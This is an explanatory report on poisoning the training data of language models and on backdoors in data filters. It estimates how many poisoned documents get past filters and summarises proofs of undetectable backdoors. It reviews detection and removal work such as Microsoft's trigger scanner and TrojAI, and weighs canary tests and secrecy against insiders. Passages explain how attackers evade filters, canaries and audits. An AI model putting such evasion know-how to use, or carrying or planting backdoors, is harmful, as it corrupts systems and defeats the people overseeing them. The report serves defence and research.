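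Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, while 100 were too few for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when existing models were fine-tuned. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to protect them.

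Banerjee and Aarne use this result to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough for a backdoor. Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion weights and trains on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens. If a filter's recall is 99.9%, one poisoned document in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to supply about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data, to get 287,000 past the filter.

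To get k documents past a filter with recall R, an attacker needs to supply about k/(1 − R) documents. The table applies this formula to Banerjee and Aarne's example.

| Recall | Documents needed | Tokens needed | Share of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2.9 million | 0.0000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
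| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

The last column understates how much an excellent filter helps. Souly and colleagues' main finding is that the share of poisoned data is a poor guide to danger, and it is also a poor guide to how hard the attacker's task is. A filter with 99.9% recall forces the attacker to supply a thousand times as many documents. Someone who edits web pages by hand may be unable to supply 250,000 documents, but someone who can write directly to a company's data store can do so easily.

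The document length used in the calculation matters little. Souly and colleagues report that their poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, not 1,150, which raises the total from 287 million tokens to 420 million but doesn't change the number of documents.

Extrapolating to larger models is a bigger problem. A model with 5 trillion weights is almost 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, says it is unclear how far the trend will hold. More recent experiments don't settle this, because the additional runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) vary model size only from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights.

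Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* with a different kind of poison, which biased models towards one of two companies. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This suggests that larger models might need more poison than Banerjee and Aarne assume. However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, although those backdoors were not installed during pretraining.

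Banerjee and Aarne note that they also assume no false alarms. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, it would discard a trillion tokens to catch 287 million, and well over 99.9% of what it removed would be harmless. A developer would be unlikely to accept that unless the filter had other uses.

### Misses that come in clusters

The formula k/(1 − R) treats every poisoned document as having the same independent chance of getting through. If that were true, an attacker who supplied 250,000 documents would have roughly an even chance of getting at least 250 past a filter with 99.9% recall. About 277,000 documents would raise the chance to 95%.

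A filter is likely to catch some kinds of poison nearly every time and miss others nearly every time. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, and the filter always catches 999 of them and always misses one, its recall is 99.9%. But an attacker who uses the missed kind needs only 250 documents.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a real case in which the filters' misses appear correlated rather than independent. Several filters were tested on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary training data on the same subject and contained no garbled or harmful text that might have given them away.

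Recall can also look high because a pipeline rejects almost everything. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text on web pages and ran the pages through filters from the Olmo team's pipeline. Only 5.5% of the pages with planted text passed, which would count as a recall of 94.5%. But only 7.2% passed with ordinary comments in place of the planted text, so filtering reduced the planted text's share of the data by no more than about a quarter. The learned quality classifier accounted for little of the filtering, since it kept 47% of the planted pages that reached it.

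Graf and colleagues then included the chance that outsiders can add text to a page (3.4%) and the chance that the text survives extraction (71.9%). Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt reaches the training data, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in. This is close to what Banerjee and Aarne's formula gives for a 99.9% filter, but most of the protection comes from the difficulty of planting text and from filters that reject clean pages almost as often as poisoned ones.

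A pipeline can also pass nearly all of the poisoned data. Some website owners, angry that AI companies copy their work, use services that send plausible but wrong text and code to the companies' crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found defects such as invented facts and broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from one of these services. A public pipeline for cleaning code nevertheless passed 93.6% of that service's code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

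The pipeline mostly checks structure and format and was never meant to catch false statements, so it would be harsh to call this a failure. But developers shouldn't count such filters as a defence against poison. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), choosing fine-tuning data by quality score removes some poison, mainly openly harmful or low-scoring examples, but the high-scoring examples that remain can still make a model less safe.

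The best result for an ordinary filter comes from *Winter Soldier* (2025). Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues crafted texts that teach a model a secret response, to help data owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their dataset. A quality classifier from NVIDIA, which wasn't designed to detect poison, rated all of these texts as low quality.

The texts were easy to catch, however, because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise them. Their printed example is a jumble of unrelated words. They also don't report how many clean documents the classifier rated as low quality. In one setup they crafted 128 texts. Even if those were independent, catching all 128 would show only that recall is at least about 97.7%, with 95% confidence by the rule of three.

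At the other extreme, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, and Banerjee and Aarne add that it got past a language-model judge whose instructions explained the attack. The results at the two extremes are compatible, because a filter's recall on undisguised poison is almost no guide to its recall on poison designed to look harmless. To support a claim of 99.9% recall on just one kind of poison, an auditor would need to test the filter on about 3,000 independent examples of it and find no misses.

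## The proof that a hidden backdoor can be impossible to detect

A supplier who trains a filter and delivers the finished model has far more control over it than an outsider who can only contaminate its training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. They also proved that, for some kinds of model, even an auditor with all the weights can't find it.

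In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. A company that supplied a hazard filter could use the same trick to get weapons documents into a client's training data.

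### Two ideas from cryptography

Suppose a referee flips a coin to decide whether to give an auditor an honestly trained filter or a backdoored one. The auditor would be right half the time by guessing. The backdoor is undetectable if no program can do noticeably better in a feasible time, in which case the two kinds of filter are called computationally indistinguishable. A running time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the filter's size. A program with unlimited time might detect the backdoor, just as it could break the encryption on a bank's website.

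The other idea is the digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The company uses a secret key to turn a message into a signature, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check whether a signature matches a message. Someone without the secret key can't feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

### A backdoor that testing can't find

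The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. Under that assumption, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier, and nobody with only black-box access can detect it.

The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature made with the supplier's secret key. To see the two behave differently, an auditor would have to submit such an input, which would mean forging a signature. Any test that reliably exposed the backdoor would therefore break the signature scheme.

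Even an auditor who can read the whole model can't feasibly work out an input that sets off the backdoor. This is a much stronger result than the trigger being hard to hit by chance, which is true of any rare trigger. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", which means that someone who has seen several doctored inputs still can't make a new one.

But that auditor might notice that the model contains a signature check, which would be very odd in a text filter. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check. They left open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training procedure can be both non-replicable and invisible in the weights.

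### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

The white-box theorems cover narrower families of models. One family uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the final layer. The supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only by hiding a faint pattern in the random numbers. Someone who knows the pattern can reverse the classifier's answer with a small change to the input.

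Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody else can see the pattern by showing that a program able to tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to protect messages against quantum computers. The proof therefore rules out every feasible detector, including those nobody has invented yet, unless the lattice problems turn out to be easier than expected. It holds even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

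A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block of neural networks. It assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many measurements in a noisy dataset.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version. The supplier makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can apply it to others.

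### What follows for a supplied filter

A developer who buys a filter from an untrusted party can't rule out a backdoor by testing the filter. Inspecting the weights can't rule one out either, because some models have backdoors that no feasible inspection can detect.

A supplier could offer a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. If the supplier also chose the random numbers, that proof wouldn't be enough, so the buyer would have to provide them or check where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such a proof protects only against a supplier who rents out computing power. A buyer who relies on the supplier to design the training procedure has a harder problem.

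The theorems describe the worst a supplier could do if it had cryptographic skill and intended to cheat. They don't show that ordinary filters contain hidden backdoors, or how often anyone has planted one. They also don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data can usually be detected, because existing methods can pick up the statistical traces of poisoning.

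None of the filters in the earlier cases belongs to the model families that the white-box theorems cover. FineWeb-Edu's encoder, for example, has many trained layers. A filter that puts a small trained layer on top of a frozen encoder is more similar to those families, but the proof doesn't cover it because its features are learned rather than drawn at random. Nobody has proved that such filters are safe, but the risk is less certain than the strongest theorem might suggest.

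### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A backdoor does no harm until someone uses it, and by then the data contains a document that triggers it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to study when the defender can recognise such a document.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest classifier.
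2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest one on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender collects a sample of ordinary inputs, records the suspect classifier's answers, and trains a substitute classifier on them. The backdoor changes so few answers that the sample probably contains none of the changed ones. The substitute should therefore predict the answer that the suspect classifier would give to the input in question without the backdoor. If the suspect classifier gives a different answer, the backdoor may be responsible. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

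How well this works depends on how flexible the type of classifier is. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of that type could sort in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

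A linear filter with a vocabulary of two million words could sort two million one-word pages in any way, because each word has its own contribution, so d is at least two million. The defender then needs ε to be well below one in two million. In a pool the size of Olmo's, one in two million is about 4,850 pages, so a backdoor that let through only the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would qualify, although the unknown constant makes this a rough guide. The substitute would also have to learn from far more than two million pages.

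Real defenders have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of classifier that a program can learn efficiently from examples. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so there is no general guarantee of an efficient defence for them.

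Choosing the trigger at random also greatly favors the defender. Christiano and colleagues include this assumption because the attacker would otherwise win too easily. The assumption fits an attacker who wants to get an existing page past a filter better than one who writes a new page and can include any odd phrase. The second attacker seems more likely in a poisoning attack, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

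### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without checking for germs first.

A faulty calculator illustrates the method. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 (it keeps only the last two digits) gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. A user who wants 20 + 30 can pick a random number, say 57, and ask the program to add 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The program gets 150, or 50 modulo 100.

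The user has the right answer without asking for 20 + 30, so it doesn't matter if someone tampered with that sum. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error quickly becomes very small.

The 2024 paper applies this idea to several kinds of prediction problem. If the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, the defender can run the suspect model on random but related inputs and combine the outputs into a safe prediction for the original input. If the labels depend on only a few features, or follow a shallow decision tree, the defender can build a whole clean model. Either way, the result is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

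These methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the supplied model that the defender can't check. They do, however, assume that the correct answers follow one of these simple patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can work for every possible distribution of data.

Nobody has shown that educational value or hazardousness follows such a pattern. There is also no obvious way to replace a web page with random ordinary pages whose scores determine its correct score. For now, the result is more useful as evidence that backdoors can be removed in principle than as a tool for cleaning a text filter.

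The 2022 paper analyses a simpler option for image filters. The developer makes several copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and averages the filter's scores, which cancels any change to the image that is small compared with the noise. But a supplier who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, and adding more noise to counter it makes the filter less accurate.

A little further training may not help either. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size and with identical outputs, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) doesn't change it. However, a buyer who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

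### Retraining from trusted data

The simplest response to a suspect filter is to discard its weights and train a new one on data the developer trusts. This removes any backdoor that existed only in the old weights. Retraining may cost too much for very large models, and the 2024 paper notes that a removal method is useful only if it takes less work than learning from scratch. But most data filters are small, so retraining them is much more realistic. Building and running even the two-stage Deep Ignorance filter would have added less than 1% to the cost of training the main model.

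Trustworthy data is probably the larger expense, because contaminated examples, a compromised annotator model or a compromised encoder could put the same backdoor into the new filter. The developer also has to generate the random numbers for the training run.

Some suppliers have data that a buyer can't obtain, such as OpenAI's data for CLIP. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that public data can sometimes replace it. A replacement filter will still make different decisions from the old one near the threshold, so it needs its own audit.

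A developer without trusted labels could borrow the idea behind Christiano and colleagues' defence and train a copy of the supplied filter on the filter's own decisions. Suppose one page in ten million contains the trigger and the developer runs the filter on 400,000 random pages, about as many as DCLM used to train its filter. The chance that the sample contains a triggering page is about 4%, so the copy would probably not learn the backdoor. The copy would still reproduce the filter's common mistakes and any exemption broad enough to appear in the sample.

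The developer should use the copy as the new filter rather than use it to flag pages where the two disagree. If they disagreed on just 1% of the 9.7 billion web pages in Olmo's pool, someone would have 97 million pages to read.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Detection can still work on backdoors that aren't hidden with cryptography. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor.

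The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it generate text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal response. The model also gives the trigger little weight, or "attention", when it processes the rest of the prompt.

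Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The 47 backdoored models share just two triggers and two behaviours, and most differ only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed, so they are not 47 independent tests. The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the backdoor's behaviour, but its final step for the coding models measured insecure code, so a different kind of misbehaviour would need a different check.

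Another experiment casts some doubt on whether models generally leak their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment didn't use Microsoft's full scanner, and the trigger was a theme rather than a fixed phrase, though an attacker could also choose a theme.

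Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a broader defence. The scanner requires the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only query.

### What TrojAI found

The largest body of evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen.

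The teams mainly used two approaches. In weight analysis, a detector calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as the mean and the most extreme values in each layer. A classifier trained on reference models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to predict whether the model is likely to have a backdoor. In trigger inversion, a program searches for a change to the input that would make the model misbehave. Inversion takes much more computing, but it was arguably the more successful approach as the models grew.

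The table gives one team's results for weight analysis. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 |
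| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 |
| Question answering | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

An AUC can give an idea of a detector's error rate, though it isn't one itself. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for clean and backdoored models, an AUC of 0.99 means it can catch 95% of the backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. With an AUC of 0.72, those figures are about 66% and 34%.

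Half the models in these tests had backdoors, which is surely a far higher share than among the filters developers download. If one filter in a thousand had a backdoor, even the better detector would raise more than 50 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often reacted to ordinary errors, and some models had "natural trojans", which are shortcuts a model learns from its data and an attacker could exploit as if someone had planted them. Reese and colleagues also report that methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another.

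Removing backdoors was less successful than detecting them. In one set of leaderboard results for language models, the repair method with the best overall score left the triggers working 66% of the time. Another method reduced this to 41%, but the repaired models scored 25% on the MMLU exam, the same as guessing.

### Whether these methods work on small filters

Microsoft's scanner doesn't work on a classifier that outputs only a score, because it relies on the model leaking training examples in the text it generates. The scanner also looks for abnormal output, but a backdoored hazard filter only needs to answer "keep", which is its normal answer for most pages. If the filter were a prompted language model that answered yes or no, the scanner could run on it, but the backdoored answer would still look normal.

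Trigger inversion should be more useful. A filter has only two outcomes, so a program can search for a phrase that lowers the hazard score of many weapons documents at once. If it finds one, the auditor may not be able to tell whether someone planted the weakness or the filter learned it by accident. The developer should fix it either way, since an attacker could use it.

An auditor of a fastText filter often doesn't need the search. A linear model is too simple to contain a signature check, and a trigger is hard to hide because the model averages the contributions. Suppose a hazardous page has 500 n-grams that contribute −1 each on average, and the filter keeps pages with a mean above zero. A single added trigger would need a contribution of more than 500, which would stand out in a sorted list. An attacker could instead repeat a weaker trigger, but a page that contains the same phrase a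 hundred times is easy to spot by other means. The slots that word pairs share remain a weak point, since an auditor can't trace a suspicious value there to one pair.

Weight analysis looks the most promising for encoder filters. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on TrojAI's question-answering models, which averaged about 570 megabytes, roughly the size of an encoder filter. Another team first subtracted the weights of the original pretrained model, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning, and raised its AUC on the same task from 0.90 to 0.97. An auditor could do the same with any filter built on a public encoder, but a supplier who knew about the test could adjust the weights to evade it.

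The auditor would also need reference models that resemble the filter. TrojAI supplied 120 for the question-answering task, some clean and some backdoored. A developer who can train that many could train a clean filter and use it instead, so weight analysis makes more sense for an outside auditor who can't replace the filter.

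## Protecting the filter inside a company: access, change control and canary tests

Retraining a filter from trusted data gives a developer a clean filter, but an employee with access to its files could later replace it. In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne urge AI companies to protect their data filters as likely targets. They name four measures: compartmentalised teams, approval of changes by several people, tamper-proof logs and canary tests. They give each measure only a sentence or two and report no trials, so any estimate of how well the measures would work has to rely on arithmetic and on research into similar problems.

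### Filter swaps and filter degradation

In a filter swap, an attacker replaces the approved filter with another, usually less accurate one. Filter degradation happens during development, so the filter is already faulty when the company approves it.

If an employee copies last year's hazard filter over the current one the night before a training run, anyone who compares the running filter with the approved one can discover the swap. The same comparison would show no difference if the employee had instead marked 500 weapons documents as harmless before the team trained the filter, because the approved filter would itself be faulty.

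An insider may be able to change what the filter removes without touching its weights, by editing the threshold, a single number in a settings file. Changing the threshold can matter as much as changing the filter. In the final training phase of Deep Ignorance, a higher threshold would have cut removals by more than half.

Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to keep their filters confidential. Their report opens with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives steal engineers' login details and work out what kinds of data get past a company's filters. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned data of those kinds, without having to alter the filters.

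People with legitimate access are especially hard to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne mention junior engineers, who work with the data and the training pipeline every day, and executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

### Teams, approvals and logs

Under compartmentalisation, different teams build different stages of the filtering, and most employees never learn how the whole pipeline works. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, one team detects spam and another deals with steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking data. This is mainly a defence against leaks. A member of the spam team could tell an outsider how to get past the spam filter, but the next stage might still catch the outsider's poisoned data. Separate teams also limit degradation, since one person can spoil only one stage. Compartmentalisation doesn't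 protect against someone who can overwrite the finished files.

Requiring several people to approve each change protects better against swaps. Approvers can read the changed lines in ordinary software, but they can't do this with most learned filters, because retraining can change millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Their approval is therefore only about as reliable as the test results they see before giving it. To protect against degradation too, the rule would have to cover the labelled examples, the annotator model's prompt and the threshold. It would also have to apply to executives, who have the most power and could otherwise ignore it.

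A log records who changed a filter, when, and with whose approval. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs, though a company can settle for tamper-evident ones, in which any later edit leaves a trace. A log doesn't prevent a swap, but it lets investigators work out which training runs used the wrong filter, and the prospect of an investigation may deter an insider. A log helps less with degradation, because it might show that an employee changed 500 labels without showing that the new labels were wrong.

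Somebody also has to read the log. Banerjee makes the same point about tampering with a model's weights in an earlier article for The Substrate, the newsletter of the institute's compute policy team. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and could use them to spot sudden damage, but he wouldn't be surprised if they were moving too fast to check.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which keep companies from adopting them. They also say that compartmentalisation could lead to worse filters and concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole pipeline. An engineer who can't see what the next stage catches may let through bad data that the next stage also misses. The few people who know the whole pipeline also become obvious targets for recruitment by a foreign intelligence service.

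### A canary test with 3,000 documents

A canary is a planted item that a sound filter must reject. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using known malicious samples as canaries. If some get through, someone may have compromised the filter.

Suppose a team writes 3,000 hazardous documents, mixes them into the incoming data, and finds that the filter rejects every one. The team can then be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the filter misses fewer than about 0.1% of similar documents.

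If tampering has raised the filter's miss rate to p, the chance that at least one of k canaries will get through and expose the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Miss rate after tampering | Chance of detection, 300 canaries | Chance of detection, 3,000 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The bound of 0.1% holds only if the team chose the canaries without consulting the filter. A realistic hazard filter might miss 10% of its target content, so about 300 of 3,000 canaries chosen this way would get through on the first day. If the team instead uses only documents that the filter already rejects, the canaries make a good alarm, because any that get through later mean something has changed. But they can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because the first clean result is guaranteed. A team that wants both an alarm and an estimate needs two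 sets of documents.

The canaries also have to cover the kinds of content that matter. If the team divides its 3,000 documents equally among 30 kinds of hazard, each kind gets 100, and a clean result shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 3%. Someone who has taught the filter to ignore one kind might escape notice if that kind has only a few canaries, and would escape notice if it has none.

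A canary test can reveal that a filter has become generally worse, but it can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the canaries. The canaries are unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. If one document in a million contained the trigger phrase, the chance that any of the 3,000 canaries did would be about 0.3%, and an attacker can choose a much rarer phrase.

A filter that rejects everything would pass a canary test made up only of documents it should reject. An attacker who wants to weaken the company's next model, rather than plant something in it, might try to make the filter discard good data. The team should therefore also test the filter with harmless documents that it must keep.

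Harmless documents also help show whether a pipeline is removing canaries for reasons other than their hazardous content. Graf and colleagues found that the Olmo team's filters rejected almost as many pages with ordinary comments as pages with planted text. If a canary disappears from such a pipeline, an earlier stage may have dropped it as a duplicate or for having too many symbols. The team running the test has to record which stage removed each canary, or feed the canaries directly to the learned filter. Before training starts, it also has to remove any canary that got through, so that the test doesn't add hazardous text to the training data.

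### Comparing scores with a record

Engineers often check encryption software with a known-answer test, in which they run the program on fixed inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A company could check a filter the same way by recording the approved filter's scores on a fixed set of documents, then running the installed filter on the same documents before each use and comparing the scores.

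Suppose the approved filter gave a page a score of 0.7315. If the installed filter gives 0.7315, or 0.7314 because a different chip rounds differently, nothing looks wrong. If it gives 0.6902, it is probably a different filter. A canary test might miss this swap, because both filters could make the same keep-or-reject decision on every canary. Exact scores are much harder to match by accident, since even a filter retrained on the same data from a different random starting point would almost certainly score many documents differently.

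The two tests have different blind spots.

| Tampering | Canary test | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation before approval | Can reveal it if the canaries cover the weakness | Misses it, because the recorded scores came from the degraded filter |
| Swap for a less accurate filter | Usually reveals it | Reveals it |
| Swap for an equally accurate filter | May miss it | Reveals it |
| Changed threshold | Reveals it if a canary scores between the old and new thresholds | Misses it if the test compares only scores |
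| Copy of the approved filter with a backdoor added | Misses it without the trigger | Misses it without the trigger |

The last row follows from the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, which changes a model's output only when the input contains a valid signature. On all other inputs, the altered filter's scores would match the approved filter's exactly. The two files would still differ, so a cryptographic hash would expose the change if the company had recorded the hash of a clean version.

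The team should include some canaries that score just high enough for removal, to catch a changed threshold. These canaries are also the most likely to reveal mild degradation of the filter. If tampering lowered a document's hazard score from 0.99 to 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 would still remove it, and the test would miss the change.

### Tests that the audited party knows

Both tests become much weaker once the person under suspicion knows what is in them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives an example from outside data filtering. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. The company repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them.

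*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of deception in fairness audits. A regulator checks whether a company's model treats two groups equally, but the company may show the regulator a different model from the one its customers use. The regulator has some idea of how an honest model would behave, perhaps from a dataset with known correct answers, and accepts a model only if it is both fair and plausible. The paper proves that if the company knows the regulator's standard of plausibility, it can always pass by presenting a model that meets both requirements.

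The proof is short. Let F be the set of fair models and H the set of models the regulator would find plausible. The company needs a model in both sets. At least one must exist, because otherwise the regulator could have called the company unfair without an audit. A company that knows both sets can pick such a model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't rely on public datasets, and then study what a regulator can achieve with a private one.

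The theorem is about fairness, but it applies more or less directly to filters if F is the set of filters that reject every canary and H is the set that reproduce the recorded scores. An insider who has both lists of documents could write a program that passes both tests by looking up the right answer for each listed document and letting every other document through. A colleague who read the program would notice, so a company can catch this more easily than an outside auditor who sees only scores.

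Godinot and colleagues also give a formula for partial secrecy. In their setting, a canary is a question whose honest answer the auditor already knows, and q is the chance that the audited party fails to recognise it as a test. Adapted to filters, the chance that at least one canary exposes the tampering becomes

1 − (1 − qp)^k,

where p is again the miss rate on documents that the insider doesn't recognise. With 3,000 canaries and a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 95% if the insider recognises none of them. If the insider recognises nine out of ten, it falls to 26%, and the company would need 30,000 canaries to make up the difference.

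One proposed defense against falsified audit answers is to hide which answers the auditor checks. The company has to answer a large set of questions, and the auditor reads only some of the answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. Because the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing.

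A data pipeline handles enough pages to hide canaries among them. In a pool the size of Olmo's 9.7 billion web pages, 3,000 canaries would make up about one page in three million. But they also have to look like the rest of the pool. An insider could easily pick them out if a language model wrote them all in the same style and they arrived from the same folder in the same hour. The people who build the filter shouldn't have the list of canaries. The team that keeps it should replace canaries regularly, because an engineer who investigates a failed canary learns what it looks like.

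### Whether to keep the filter secret too

Keeping canary documents secret is fairly uncontroversial, since a company can still describe its testing method publicly. Deciding whether to keep the filter itself secret is harder. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author presents as a rough research note, suggests that companies could restrict knowledge of their filtering methods if research shows that attackers gain a lot from practising against the filters.

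According to the earlier calculation, an attacker who has never seen a filter with 99.9% recall has to publish about 250,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past it. An attacker with a copy can test 250,000 drafts privately and publish only the 250 that pass. The filter then offers almost no protection, although its recall on the drafts hasn't changed. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning from outside as "spray and pray" because the attacker usually can't tell which data will survive filtering, and a copy of the filter removes much of that uncertainty.

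If a company keeps its filter secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in it. The outside audits of FineWeb-Edu, DataComp and LAION-5B all depended on developers releasing their filters or data.

Security engineers have also long objected to relying on secrecy, or "security through obscurity". In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Designs leak, and an organisation that relies on a secret design may then have no defence left. A key is short and easy to replace, but a filter has no equivalent of a key. The company can retrain the filter, but the new version will probably share many of the old one's blind spots if the training data is similar.

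Filters may also be hard to keep secret. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that secrets about algorithms are much harder to protect than a model's weights because they can be as short as a couple of lines of code. That claim isn't specifically about data filters, but a filter's prompt and threshold could easily be that short. The talk also warns that stolen secrets can lead to "more informed sabotage attacks", which is a reason to try to keep filters secret anyway.

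The value of keeping a filter secret depends on its purpose. Nobody wrote the biology papers in Deep Ignorance's training pool to fool a hazard filter, so publishing that filter probably did little to help anyone evade it, and it let others check the filter. Secrecy is more useful for a filter against deliberate poisoning, because attackers will adapt to the filter. But secrecy works best against weak attackers, since the foreign intelligence services and insiders that Banerjee and Aarne consider most dangerous are also the most likely to obtain a copy.

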